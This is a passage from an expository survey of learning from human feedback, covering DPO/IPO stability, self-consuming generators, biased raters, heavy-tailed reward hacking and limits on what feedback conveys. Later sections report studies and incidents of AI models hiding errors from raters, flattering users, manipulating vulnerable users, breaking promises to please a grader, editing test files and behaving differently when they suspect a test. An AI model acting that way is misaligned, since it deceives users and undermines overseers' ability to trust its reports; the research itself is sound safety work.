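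A fitted reward can also depend on which responses were sampled, so a developer has to refit the reward model as the policy changes. Munos and colleagues point out that a model of pairwise preferences avoids this in the ideal case. The developer can extend such a model with new data, but using one does not stop the cycling.

### From IPO to DPO

DPO fits Bradley-Terry rewards to the comparisons instead of using win probabilities as scores. Near a tie, a small difference in win probability corresponds to a reward difference four times as large, so the push is four times as strong. The factor for the three-answer cycle becomes

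α² + 16λ²a²/(3β²).

With a fixed reference, on-policy sampling and nearly certain wins, IPO becomes unstable when β is below about 0.29, and DPO becomes unstable when β is below about 1.15.

The collapse theorem also applies to DPO, and the policy concentrates faster than under IPO. In the two-response example with α = 0.9, the better response ends up with a probability above 99.99% under DPO, compared with 91% under IPO. The stability guarantee also formally applies, but it requires too large a β to be useful in practice. For four responses, a fixed reference, and samples drawn half from the current policy and half uniformly, β must be at least 128.

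Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's exact solution is independent of the sampling distribution if and only if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. In that case, on-policy sampling cannot destabilise exact updates.

### Simulations with human ratings

To see how common these patterns are, Chen and colleagues used NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses per prompt, picked one of the five qualities at random for each pair, and converted the difference in ratings for that quality into a win probability. This produced 4,924 strongly transitive sets of preferences and 118 with cycles. They then ran the update rule for 3,000 rounds on each set.

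On the cyclic sets, oscillations grew on average as α or λ/β increased, although individual sets varied widely. On the transitive sets, the same changes drove the entropy towards zero. For DPO, α had little effect on the size of the oscillations. The patterns also appeared in example runs where only five simulated comparisons per pair determined the preferences.

These results come from simulating the equations, without training a language model. The cycles come largely from judging different pairs by different qualities, so 118 is not an estimate of how often real users' preferences are cyclic. The noisy runs reused a single sample of comparisons in every round, whereas a deployed system would collect new ones each round.

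### Retraining on outputs that people choose

Models can be repeatedly updated on user preferences without any preference algorithm. Image generators often show a user several candidates, the user keeps one, and the chosen images end up in the training data of later models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) model this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their model, a user picks one of n candidates with probability proportional to exp(reward), and the next model learns to reproduce the distribution of picks.

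With very many candidates, one round multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is the exact update with a moving reference and β = 1, so t rounds again equal one update with coefficient 1/t. With n candidates, one round can multiply a probability by at most n, so the policy changes more slowly when n is small.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(reward) rises each round by an amount at least proportional to the variance of exp(reward). Improvement stops only when all remaining outputs have the same reward. The limit is the initial distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward, and D(limit‖current) falls to zero. The updates therefore converge, but they remove every output with even slightly lower reward.

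Mixing in reference data changes the outcome. The table tracks two kinds of image that start out equally common, one with a reward 1 higher than the other.

| Rounds | Choice between two | Choice among very many | Choice between two, with two-thirds reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 54% |
| 5 | 93% | 99.3% | 56% |
| 10 | 99.7% | over 99.99% | 56% |

In the last column, no image can fall below two-thirds of its original probability, because reference data always make up two-thirds of the mix. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on divergence from the reference, provided that chosen outputs make up less than 1/n of the training data, where n is the number of candidates (usually four, so less than a quarter).

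The process was tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator produced almost nothing else after ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it recognised, the classes still became steadily more unequal, although none had been deliberately favoured. When the training data were one-third chosen images and two-thirds real ones, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the reward still rose before levelling off. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports similar experiments in which a limited amount of real data did not counteract deliberately misleading choices.

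### When the people choosing disagree

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) adds a second chooser. In each round, the model's owner selects outputs for training, and the public then selects which of the new model's outputs to share. According to the paper's theorem, if the owner and the public have any favourite outputs in common, only those survive. If they have none in common, the paper states that the owner's favourites survive and the public only chooses among them.

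The second conclusion does not follow from the paper's definitions. If both selections feed into training and there are many candidates, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(owner's reward + public's reward), whoever selects first, so the output with the highest total reward comes to dominate. An output that each side rates 0.9 would displace one that the owner rates 1 and the public rates 0. If the public's selections are not used in training, as in the paper's idealised equation, the public has no influence.

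The paper's experiment with GPT-2, a small language model, is inconclusive because the paper gives two different ranges for the owner's preference. Sentences stabilised at about four words when the public preferred five or six. The description of the set-up gives the owner's preference as one to three words, which would make four a compromise, but the figure's caption gives three to four, which would make four the owner's choice.

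Falahati and colleagues also prove that no such process can simultaneously preserve both sides' separate favourites, give the sides equal influence and be independent of the initial model. They present this as a choice of which property to give up, but giving up equal influence or independence from the initial model would not preserve both sides' separate favourites, because their process eliminates at least one side's except in exact ties.

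When users' preferences conflict, selecting training data in parallel keeps a model's outputs more varied than selecting it in sequence. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) prove that selection by several reward functions can, under certain conditions, keep the model producing competing favourites. Suppose half of users rate output A at 1 and B at 0, the other half rate them the opposite way, and each user chooses from many candidates. If the model gives A 90% of the time, one round of selection and retraining reduces this to 86%, and later rounds approach 50%. Each group's picks make up half of the training data, however rare its favourite is, so the rarer favourite becomes more common. If the two groups instead selected in turn, with the second choosing from the first's picks, their preferences would cancel and A would stay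 at 90%.

All these results assume that people's preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets exposure to the model's outputs change what users like. Retraining only on users' choices then makes the model collapse to one of several possible outputs, and an initial advantage determines which one. Including a large enough share of reference data leaves only one equilibrium, which the process reaches from any starting point.

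## Does more feedback help when the feedback is wrong?

Collecting more feedback averages out random errors but does not reduce systematic bias. Suppose one response has a true reward 0.5 higher than another, but the worse response is longer, and some raters score it 0.8 too high because of its length. The table shows how often a majority of comparisons ranks the better response first.

| Comparisons | Unbiased raters | Raters who favour length |
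|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90% | 23% |
| 101 | 99% | 7% |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% | below 0.001% |

The biased raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with a reward equal to the true one plus 0.8 for the longer response. The convergence theorems for learning from comparisons therefore still apply, but the policy converges to the optimum for the biased reward. With β = 0.5 and equal reference probabilities, the policy should give the better response 73% of the time, but it converges to giving it 35% of the time. No test on these comparisons alone can detect the bias, because unbiased raters with different tastes would produce the same data.

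Random slips also cause an error that more feedback doesn't remove. If unbiased raters press the wrong button 10% of the time and the fitted model doesn't include these slips, the estimated difference converges to 0.40 instead of 0.5. But the responses are still ranked correctly at any slip rate below one half, so the policy still moves in the right direction.

### A lower bound for rare, unreliable prompts

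Bias often affects only some prompts. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, models this with a fraction α of "hard" prompts and two possible worlds, whose true rewards differ only on those prompts. In the first world, a label on a hard prompt favours the better answer with probability 1/2 + ε, and in the second with probability 1/2 − ε. Labels on all other prompts are coin flips. Let γ be the value lost by following the policy that is best for the wrong world. The theorem states that, after n queries, every learning method has a shortfall in at least one world of at least

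(γ/4) exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε·atanh(2ε), or about 8ε² when ε is small.

The proof bounds how different the labels from the two worlds can look. Each query draws a hard prompt with probability at most α, and a query that does so adds at most κ to the KL divergence between the distributions of feedback in the two worlds. By a standard inequality, a small divergence implies a minimum probability of picking the wrong world.

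The theorem's lower bound on the shortfall falls exponentially as n grows, so it doesn't imply the exponential sample complexity described in Gaikwad's online abstract. Solving for n shows that reducing the shortfall to η takes at least log(γ/(4η))/(ακ) queries, which is of order 1/(αε²), the usual count for telling two hypotheses apart. Halving α doubles this minimum, and halving ε roughly quadruples it. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, reducing the shortfall to γ/100 takes at least about 790 queries.

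The definitions contain a more serious problem. Suppose a hard prompt has two answers, where A is better in the first world and B is better in the second. In the first world, labels favour A with probability 1/2 + ε. In the second, they favour B with probability 1/2 − ε, so they also favour A with probability 1/2 + ε. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so no number of them can distinguish the two. If the worlds differ only in that the rewards of A and B are swapped, every method has a shortfall of at least γ/2 in one of them, however much feedback it collects.

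The stated inequality is still true, but it is far too optimistic for biased feedback. The proof's calculation covers a different case, in which labels lean towards A in the first world and B in the second. Those labels favour the better answer in both worlds, so they are noisy but not biased.

### What knowing the unreliable prompts changes

Gaikwad also considers an oracle that flags every hard prompt. The learner draws prompts until the oracle flags one, requests a label for it, and repeats this until a majority vote is reliable. The paper gives a bound of log(γ/η)/(2αε²) queries, but this counts the prompts drawn, most of which need no label. The table gives the number of prompts drawn and the number of labels requested for a shortfall of γ/100, assuming the labels are noisy but honest.

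| α | ε | Minimum prompts, by the lower bound | Prompts drawn with the oracle | Labels bought with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 790 | 4,600 | 230 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 16,000 | 92,000 | 920 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 4 million | 23 million | 23,000 |

The lower bound also counts prompts shown to the learner and has the same order as the number of prompts needed with the oracle, so the two theorems do not prove that the oracle removes a barrier. The oracle does save labels. In the first row, a learner that could not recognise hard prompts and took a vote over all prompts would need about 92,000 labels, because the coin flips would dilute the signal.

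If the labels are truly biased, flagging the prompts is not enough, because the vote comes out the same in both worlds. The learner also needs to know the direction of the bias or have a trusted source of labels. Experts who are right 90% of the time would settle the first row's question with 15 labels. The number is this small because one question decides every hard prompt in this model. Real biases can point in different directions on different topics, and each would need its own trusted labels.

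### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters can also be wrong because the model controls what they see. Suppose a coding agent installs software successfully 70% of the time. Raters see only the log and believe that a clean log means success with probability 0.9. An agent that reports its errors receives an average rating of 0.63, while one that suppresses them receives 0.9 without succeeding more often. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the reweighted policy suppresses errors 94% of the time.

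In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem for raters who choose based on what they believe happened. They compare the policy these raters judge best with a truly optimal one. If the raters' preferred policy is not truly optimal, it must make them overestimate its work more than the optimal policy does, sacrifice real quality to make a better impression, or both. It could do the first by hiding errors, and the second by filling the log with unnecessary detail to prove that the installation worked.

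More ratings of the same logs strengthen the preference for hiding errors. Letting raters run the installed software would remove this advantage of hiding errors, because their ratings would then depend on whether the software works.

### Huge rewards at almost no divergence

The KL penalty is meant to limit the damage from a faulty reward by keeping the policy close to the reference. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the paper, the measured reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error.

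The result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0. For any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference at the same time.

The construction is simple. Choose a threshold t, scale up all responses with a reward above t until their combined probability is c/t, and scale down the rest. The few extreme responses then contribute at least about (c/t) × t = c to the average reward, however large t is. The KL divergence is at most about

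(c/t) · log(1 / P(reward > t)).

For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero. The next table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, P(reward > t) = 1/t³, with an exponential tail, P(reward > t) = e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability of a reward above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
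| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the average reward rises by about 15 in every row. In the last row, the penalty would be only 0.03 even with β = 1,000. If the extreme rewards are all errors, the user gains nothing, because the policy behaves almost exactly as before except that it very occasionally produces a worthless response with an enormous score. With the exponential tail, the average rises by about 10, which requires a divergence of at least 7.6.

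The closed-form solution is also undefined here, because its normalising constant Z is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward. Real models have a finite set of possible outputs, so Z is finite in practice, but a few extreme reward errors can dominate it.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

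In a search for texts with unusually high scores, the highest-scoring text was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35. Doing so would have raised the average reward by only 0.026. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it cannot rule out rare, much larger errors.

Light tails help most when the error is independent of the true value. The factor exp(U/β) is then the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so the exact update reweights V as if there were no error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit as β falls.

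Independence between the error and the true value V is a strong assumption, but it is not enough to assume only that the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward is exact except when V is between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with mean zero and variance 4. This error meets the weaker assumption, but the highest rewards come almost entirely from the middle range because the error varies more than V does. As one selects for ever higher rewards, the average true value of the selected responses therefore approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but responses with a true value near 1 dominate the selection because they need the least error to reach a very high reward.

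### Bounded rewards and other penalties

Bounding each response's reward rules out the construction. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the increase in average reward to √(D/2), where D is the policy's KL divergence from the reference. Capping only the average reward is not enough, because with a heavy-tailed reward a policy can still reach the cap with almost no divergence and without improving its responses.

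Bounded rewards have a drawback when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if its reward had a fixed minimum. Bounds also don't correct ordinary bias, since the raters who favour length could give scores between 0 and 1 and still prefer the wrong response.

Another approach is to change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order q > 1,

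D_q(π‖π_ref) = log E_ref[ (π/π_ref)^q ] / (q − 1).

The power q heavily penalises multiplying a response's probability by a large factor, even if the response remains rare. In the heavy-tailed column of the table, the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.00003, while the order-2 Rényi divergence rises from 11.5 to 20.7. The optimal policy now multiplies probabilities by a power of the amount by which the reward exceeds a threshold, rather than by an exponential of the reward.

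Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi limit caps the increase in average reward when the reward's tails fall like exp(−t^θ) for some θ > 0. This condition covers many heavy tails but not the 1/t³ tail of the example. For that tail, an order-2 limit still caps the increase, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, because the reward has finite variance. Both results apply to the measured reward and leave open whether the true value improves.

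In their main experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model using scores from a small reward model, and used a stronger reward model only for evaluation, as a stand-in for true quality. To give the training scores heavy tails, they raised each score's absolute value to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign, which preserves the order of responses. With a KL penalty, the training score kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score rose and levelled off.

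A second experiment let the policy search for token sequences that exploit the reward model, and found a similar contrast without any artificial transformation. But both experiments used β = 1. The Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence when q is above 1, so the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty. A fairer comparison would tune β separately for each divergence.

### Correcting a biased AI judge

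Developers increasingly use language models to label comparisons because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. AI judges have known biases, including a preference for longer answers, for the answer shown first, and for answers from models similar to themselves. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, February 2026) proposes estimating the judge's bias from a small set of human labels and subtracting it.

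Suppose a judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of a large set of comparisons. On a smaller set that people have also labelled, the judge prefers the longer answer 68% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time. The estimated bias is 13 points, so the corrected figure for the large set is 57%. Pooling the human and judge labels would remove little of this bias. If one-fifth of the labels were human and people preferred the longer answer 55% of the time overall, the pooled figure would be 67%, and adding more data in the same proportions would not change it.

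Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the DPO loss. When the human-labelled responses come from a different model, they also weight each pair by how much more likely the current source is to produce it than that model was. Their bound on the loss in reward has one term proportional to 1/√N, for N AI labels, and another proportional to √(ν/n), for n human labels and a disagreement rate of ν between the judge and people. If the judge disagrees with people on 10% of comparisons, 2,000 human labels make the second term as small as 20,000 would without the judge. A further term reflects errors in the weights.

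A second method corrects estimated preference probabilities and does not need the Bradley-Terry model. In its bound, errors in the judge and errors in the weights appear only as a product, so this part of the bound stays small if either the judge or the weights are accurate.

The experiments are less informative than the theory. Xia and colleagues created the "biased" labels by flipping 40% of the original ones at random, then restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. In a task of writing positive film reviews, the corrected version of DPO beat the starting model in 93.3% of comparisons, compared with 83.9% for ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and 96.1% for DPO on entirely correct labels. Because the flips were random, the experiments don't show how the method handles a judge that consistently favours, say, longer responses. GPT-4o mini also supplied the "human" labels for this task.

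The correction treats the human labels as correct, so it cannot remove a bias that people share with the judge. It also requires human labels on responses like those the current model writes. A developer who keeps updating the model must therefore keep collecting new labels.

### User ratings and flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

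More of the same feedback did not expose the problem. Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who appeared to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because the user results were positive. Those results relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped train the model, so they shared the model's bias. OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of the other changes.

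OpenAI said it would test for flattery before releases and allow concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when user tests look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change should help with advice that users later regret, but not with mistakes they never discover.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and booking assistance. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while treating the others normally. Adding safety training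 or filtering the data with AI judges helped in some settings and backfired in others.

This resembles a hard set with α = 0.02, except that training leads the model to find it. The harm barely shows up in an average over all users, and the affected users give high ratings.

### Learning to please the grader

A model trained on a grader's scores might learn to do the task well or to do whatever the grader rewards. The two look the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, while the other's swapped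 the two preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on either preference.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although finishing the task required that tool. The researchers tested early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
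|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also grew in a second test, on falsifying reports, and in tests of harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders or an invented EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

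Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks with exploitable tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. In one coding-style test, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. The documents did not mention test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

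The evidence for growth during training comes from one run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents might also change more than the intended belief. Still, the pattern is expected from the convergence theorems, because their target depends only on the reward the algorithm receives. If that reward is the grader's score, a model that pursues the grader's approval at the user's expense can be moving steadily towards the target.

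### Trusted labels and audits

An audit replaces some of the usual ratings with judgements from people who have more time, information or expertise. It can include examples of a rare problem without being very large. If 2% of conversations contain manipulation, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one such conversation. The auditors must then recognise the manipulation, which the affected users did not. A developer who already suspects certain prompts can concentrate the expensive judgements there, as with Gaikwad's oracle. One way Gaikwad suggests to find these prompts is to train two preference models on different data and flag the prompts on which they disagree.

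Højmark and colleagues call on AI companies to audit models for reward-seeking throughout training. Ordinary behavioural tests may miss it, because a reward-seeking model has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test. When the researchers stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated it as a trap. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote code in the style that users preferred after concluding that it was being tested. Changing a model's beliefs through fine-tuning is meant to avoid this problem, but the researchers doubt that it will keep working if more capable models notice the change.

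## What does correct feedback still leave undetermined?

Correct rejections don't show how a user would rank the acceptable answers. Exact updates preserve the relative probabilities of those answers, so as the unacceptable ones lose probability, the policy approaches the original model's distribution restricted to the acceptable set.

Suppose the user in the four-answer example accepts both R₁ and R₂, but ideally wants R₂ nine times out of ten. The original model gives R₁ twice the probability of R₂, and no number of rejections of W₁ and W₂ changes that ratio. The divergence from the user's ideal splits into two terms:

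D(π*‖π) = −log π(acceptable set) + D(π*‖π restricted to the acceptable set).

Rejections shrink the logarithmic term from 1.204 towards zero. The other term starts at 0.704 and stays there.

A ROSA conversation ends at the first accepted answer. With exact updates and a fixed prompt, that answer is R₁ two-thirds of the time, whether it arrives on the first turn or the tenth. The same is true of an unchanged model that keeps trying until it succeeds. The updates make the model succeed sooner but don't change how likely the user is to get each acceptable answer.

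Wei and colleagues claim in their abstract that the policy is guaranteed to converge to the user's preference as the number of interactions grows. In the appendix, they prove a narrower result and state that rejection alone cannot identify a preferred distribution among acceptable answers. The difference hardly matters for a mathematics problem, where any correct solution will do, but it matters for a letter of condolence, where a user might accept a stiff draft and still much prefer a warm one. The letter's tone then depends on the original model's tendencies, unless the user compares acceptable drafts or scores them differently.

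### How much a yes or no can convey

A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit of information. Ten replies can form at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, and each sequence can lead to only one guess. If a million targets are equally likely, the chance of naming the right one after ten replies is therefore at most about 0.1%. Identifying it with certainty takes at least 20 replies, since 2¹⁹ is about 524,000 and 2²⁰ is about 1,049,000.

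A conversation that stops at the first success conveys even less information. With a limit of ten turns, it has only eleven possible outcomes (success at one of the ten turns, or no success), so it conveys at most 3.5 bits.

Twenty replies are enough only if each one rules out half of the remaining targets, and a verdict on a complete answer rarely does. If the user has a 1% chance of accepting each answer, a reply carries 0.08 bits on average and the minimum rises to about 250 replies. Mistakes also raise the minimum. If the user gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, each reply carries at most 0.53 bits, so reliable identification takes at least 38 replies.

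These minimums apply to identifying the target. Finding one acceptable answer can take far fewer replies if many answers are acceptable.

### People as a limited channel

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies similar reasoning to people who cannot fully work out or express what they want. A person's true target becomes an internal judgement, which then becomes feedback, and information can be lost at both stages. The capacity C is the most information that can pass through the narrower stage, averaged over contexts.

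The theorem assumes M equally likely targets, independent of the context. Each target has an action with a loss of at most ε, and acting on the wrong target costs at least ε + Δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. With natural logarithms, the average loss of any learner is then at least

(ε + Δ) · [ 1 − (C + log 2) / log M ],

or zero if this is negative. For a million targets, with a loss of 0 for the right one and 1 for any other, the minimum loss is 0.90 with one bit of feedback and 0.45 with ten. Reducing the loss to 0.1 requires at least 17 bits.

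In the theorem, the learner gets only one piece of feedback about the target it must act on, and every other example in the dataset concerns a separately drawn target. Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot overcome this limit, because the formula does not contain the size of the dataset. However, a user who answers 20 well-chosen questions about the same target can supply 20 bits, enough to reduce the minimum loss to zero. The theorem therefore limits what a model can infer from a new user's single rating, but it does not show that a long conversation, or a large dataset about one stable target, must fail.

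The paper pairs this lower limit with an upper limit on the loss that also depends on C. Substituting the paper's bound on the complexity of the learned model makes the upper limit at least √(C/2), however large the dataset. For a capacity of three bits or more, the upper limit therefore exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, and rules out no possible loss.

### What richer replies add

A user can also explain what is wrong. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyses a task with L steps and n options per step, where only the fully correct sequence succeeds. Six steps with ten options each give a million possible sequences. The last column shows the maximum number of wrong attempts a careful learner could make before finding the correct sequence.

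| Feedback on a wrong attempt | Difficulty grows like | Most wrong attempts, six steps and ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Something is wrong | n^L | 999,999 |
| Position of the first mistake | n·L | 54 |
| Position and correction of the first mistake | L | 6 |
| The whole correct sequence | constant | 1 |

The first figure is far above the minimum of 20 because each rejection rules out only one sequence in a million. Pointing to the first mistake rules out every sequence that has the same steps up to and including that mistake, and confirms the steps before it.

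Xu and colleagues measure difficulty by the "transfer eluder dimension", which is how long a learner can keep meeting actions whose rewards remain uncertain despite all earlier feedback. Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis about the task that fits the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest reward under any of them. Its regret over T rounds grows like T^(3/4) times the square root of the transfer eluder dimension, so its average regret per round approaches zero.

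This guarantee holds only if the true hypothesis is among the candidates and the learner can recognise when a comment contradicts a hypothesis. The true hypothesis must also fit the feedback, on average, at least as well as any other, which rules out systematically biased feedback. In tests on Battleship and Minesweeper, a Claude model using a version of HELiX collected more reward than the same model with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The language model had to generate the hypotheses itself, and Xu and colleagues are unsure how well current models do this.

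Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, study users with K hidden requirements among H candidates, such as wanting a film from the 1990s. Their algorithm, TRACE, tests one candidate requirement at a time by producing several answers that satisfy it, and adopts the candidate only if no reply contradicts it. When replies can only contradict candidates, the number of candidates to test grows in proportion to H, up to logarithms. When a reply names a missing requirement with probability p, the number grows like K/p.

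In the code-guessing game Mastermind with K = 3, when replies could only contradict, TRACE tested an average of 9 candidates for H = 9 and 51 for H = 60. With named requirements, the averages were 4 and 18. The theorem's constants are less favourable, so with perfect naming and 95% confidence, the guarantee for named requirements is better than the one for contradiction alone only when there are more than about 100 candidates.

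Testing also protects against misread comments. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the named requirements with wrong ones in a film recommendation task, TRACE still succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 8% for the best method that adopted requirements immediately.

Their theorem guarantees an answer that meets all K requirements, but not the best such answer, so the choice among acceptable answers stays open here too. The remaining loss can be as large as the difference in value between the best and worst of these answers. Identifying the requirements also doesn't ensure that the final answer meets them. In a travel-planning test, TRACE identified all the listed requirements in 84% of cases with one language model and 86% with another, but the share of final plans that passed every check was 16% with the first model and 90% with the second.

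### From one prompt to another

The ROSA bounds cover one prompt at a time. Without a further assumption, feedback on that prompt implies nothing about any other.

Suppose two users agree about every answer to prompt x, but for prompt x′ the first accepts only answer a and the second accepts only answer b. Their feedback on x is identical, so an algorithm that learns only from that feedback produces the same policy for both users on x′. If that policy gives a with probability q, the first user gets an unacceptable answer with probability 1 − q and the second with probability at least q. At least one user therefore gets an unacceptable answer half the time or more, however much feedback they gave on x.

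Several theorems about learning from comparisons avoid this problem by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with the same weights for every prompt. Feedback on one prompt then carries over to others, but only for features that varied among the answers compared. If a user has only compared short emails with long ones, any weight on humour fits the feedback equally well. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the model would choose a joking reply over a serious one 88% of the time if that weight were +0.2, but 12% of the time if it were −0.2.

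In a neural network, feedback on one task also affects other tasks through shared parameters, whether or not the developer wants this. The effect can help, as when Wei and colleagues kept ROSA's updates from one task to the next and found a small gain on programming tasks, but their theorem does not predict whether it will help or harm.

### Several users behind one dataset

Pooled feedback can hide differences between users. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a few users badly need this information.

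The table adds numbers to the example. It compares two populations in which 80% of students have high incomes, and shows how much each group gains or loses when the chatbot mentions the grant instead of something else.

| | High-income students | Low-income students | Average | Comparisons favouring the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | −1 | +20 | +3.2 | 20% |
| Second population | −1 | +2 | −0.4 | 20% |

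If students always choose the answer that is more useful to them, both populations produce the same comparisons, even though mentioning the grant is better on average in one and worse in the other. Therefore, no amount of pooled data can distinguish the two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always identify the ranking by average benefit.

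A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to comparisons of random pairs instead ranks responses by their average chance of winning, a voting rule known as the Borda count. In both populations, the fitted reward for mentioning the grant is 1.39 lower than for the alternative. With equal reference probabilities, the reweighted policy mentions the grant in 20% of answers at β = 1, but in only about one in a million at β = 0.1. Raters who understand this have a reason to misreport their preferences to shift the result.

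Recording each student's income would help more than collecting more comparisons, because the chatbot could then mention the grant to those who need it. When such information is missing, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of rewards for each response, with a wide range indicating disagreement. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

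They also scored each response by the low end of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, this cautious version preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66% compared with 68%. The method can reveal disagreement, but it learns from the same pooled comparisons, so it cannot always recover the average benefit either.

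### When the target moves

People also change their minds. Let π*_k be the target at turn k. Like a change of prompt, each change of target adds a term to the telescoped bound for correct rejections:

D(π*_K‖π_K) ≤ D(π*₁‖π₀) − C (p₁ + … + p_K) + (shift₁ + … + shift_{K−1}),

where shift_k = D(π*_{k+1}‖π_k) − D(π*_k‖π_k).

The shift is the change in divergence when the target moves and the policy stays still. The bound guarantees overall progress only if the gains from rejections add up to more than the shifts.

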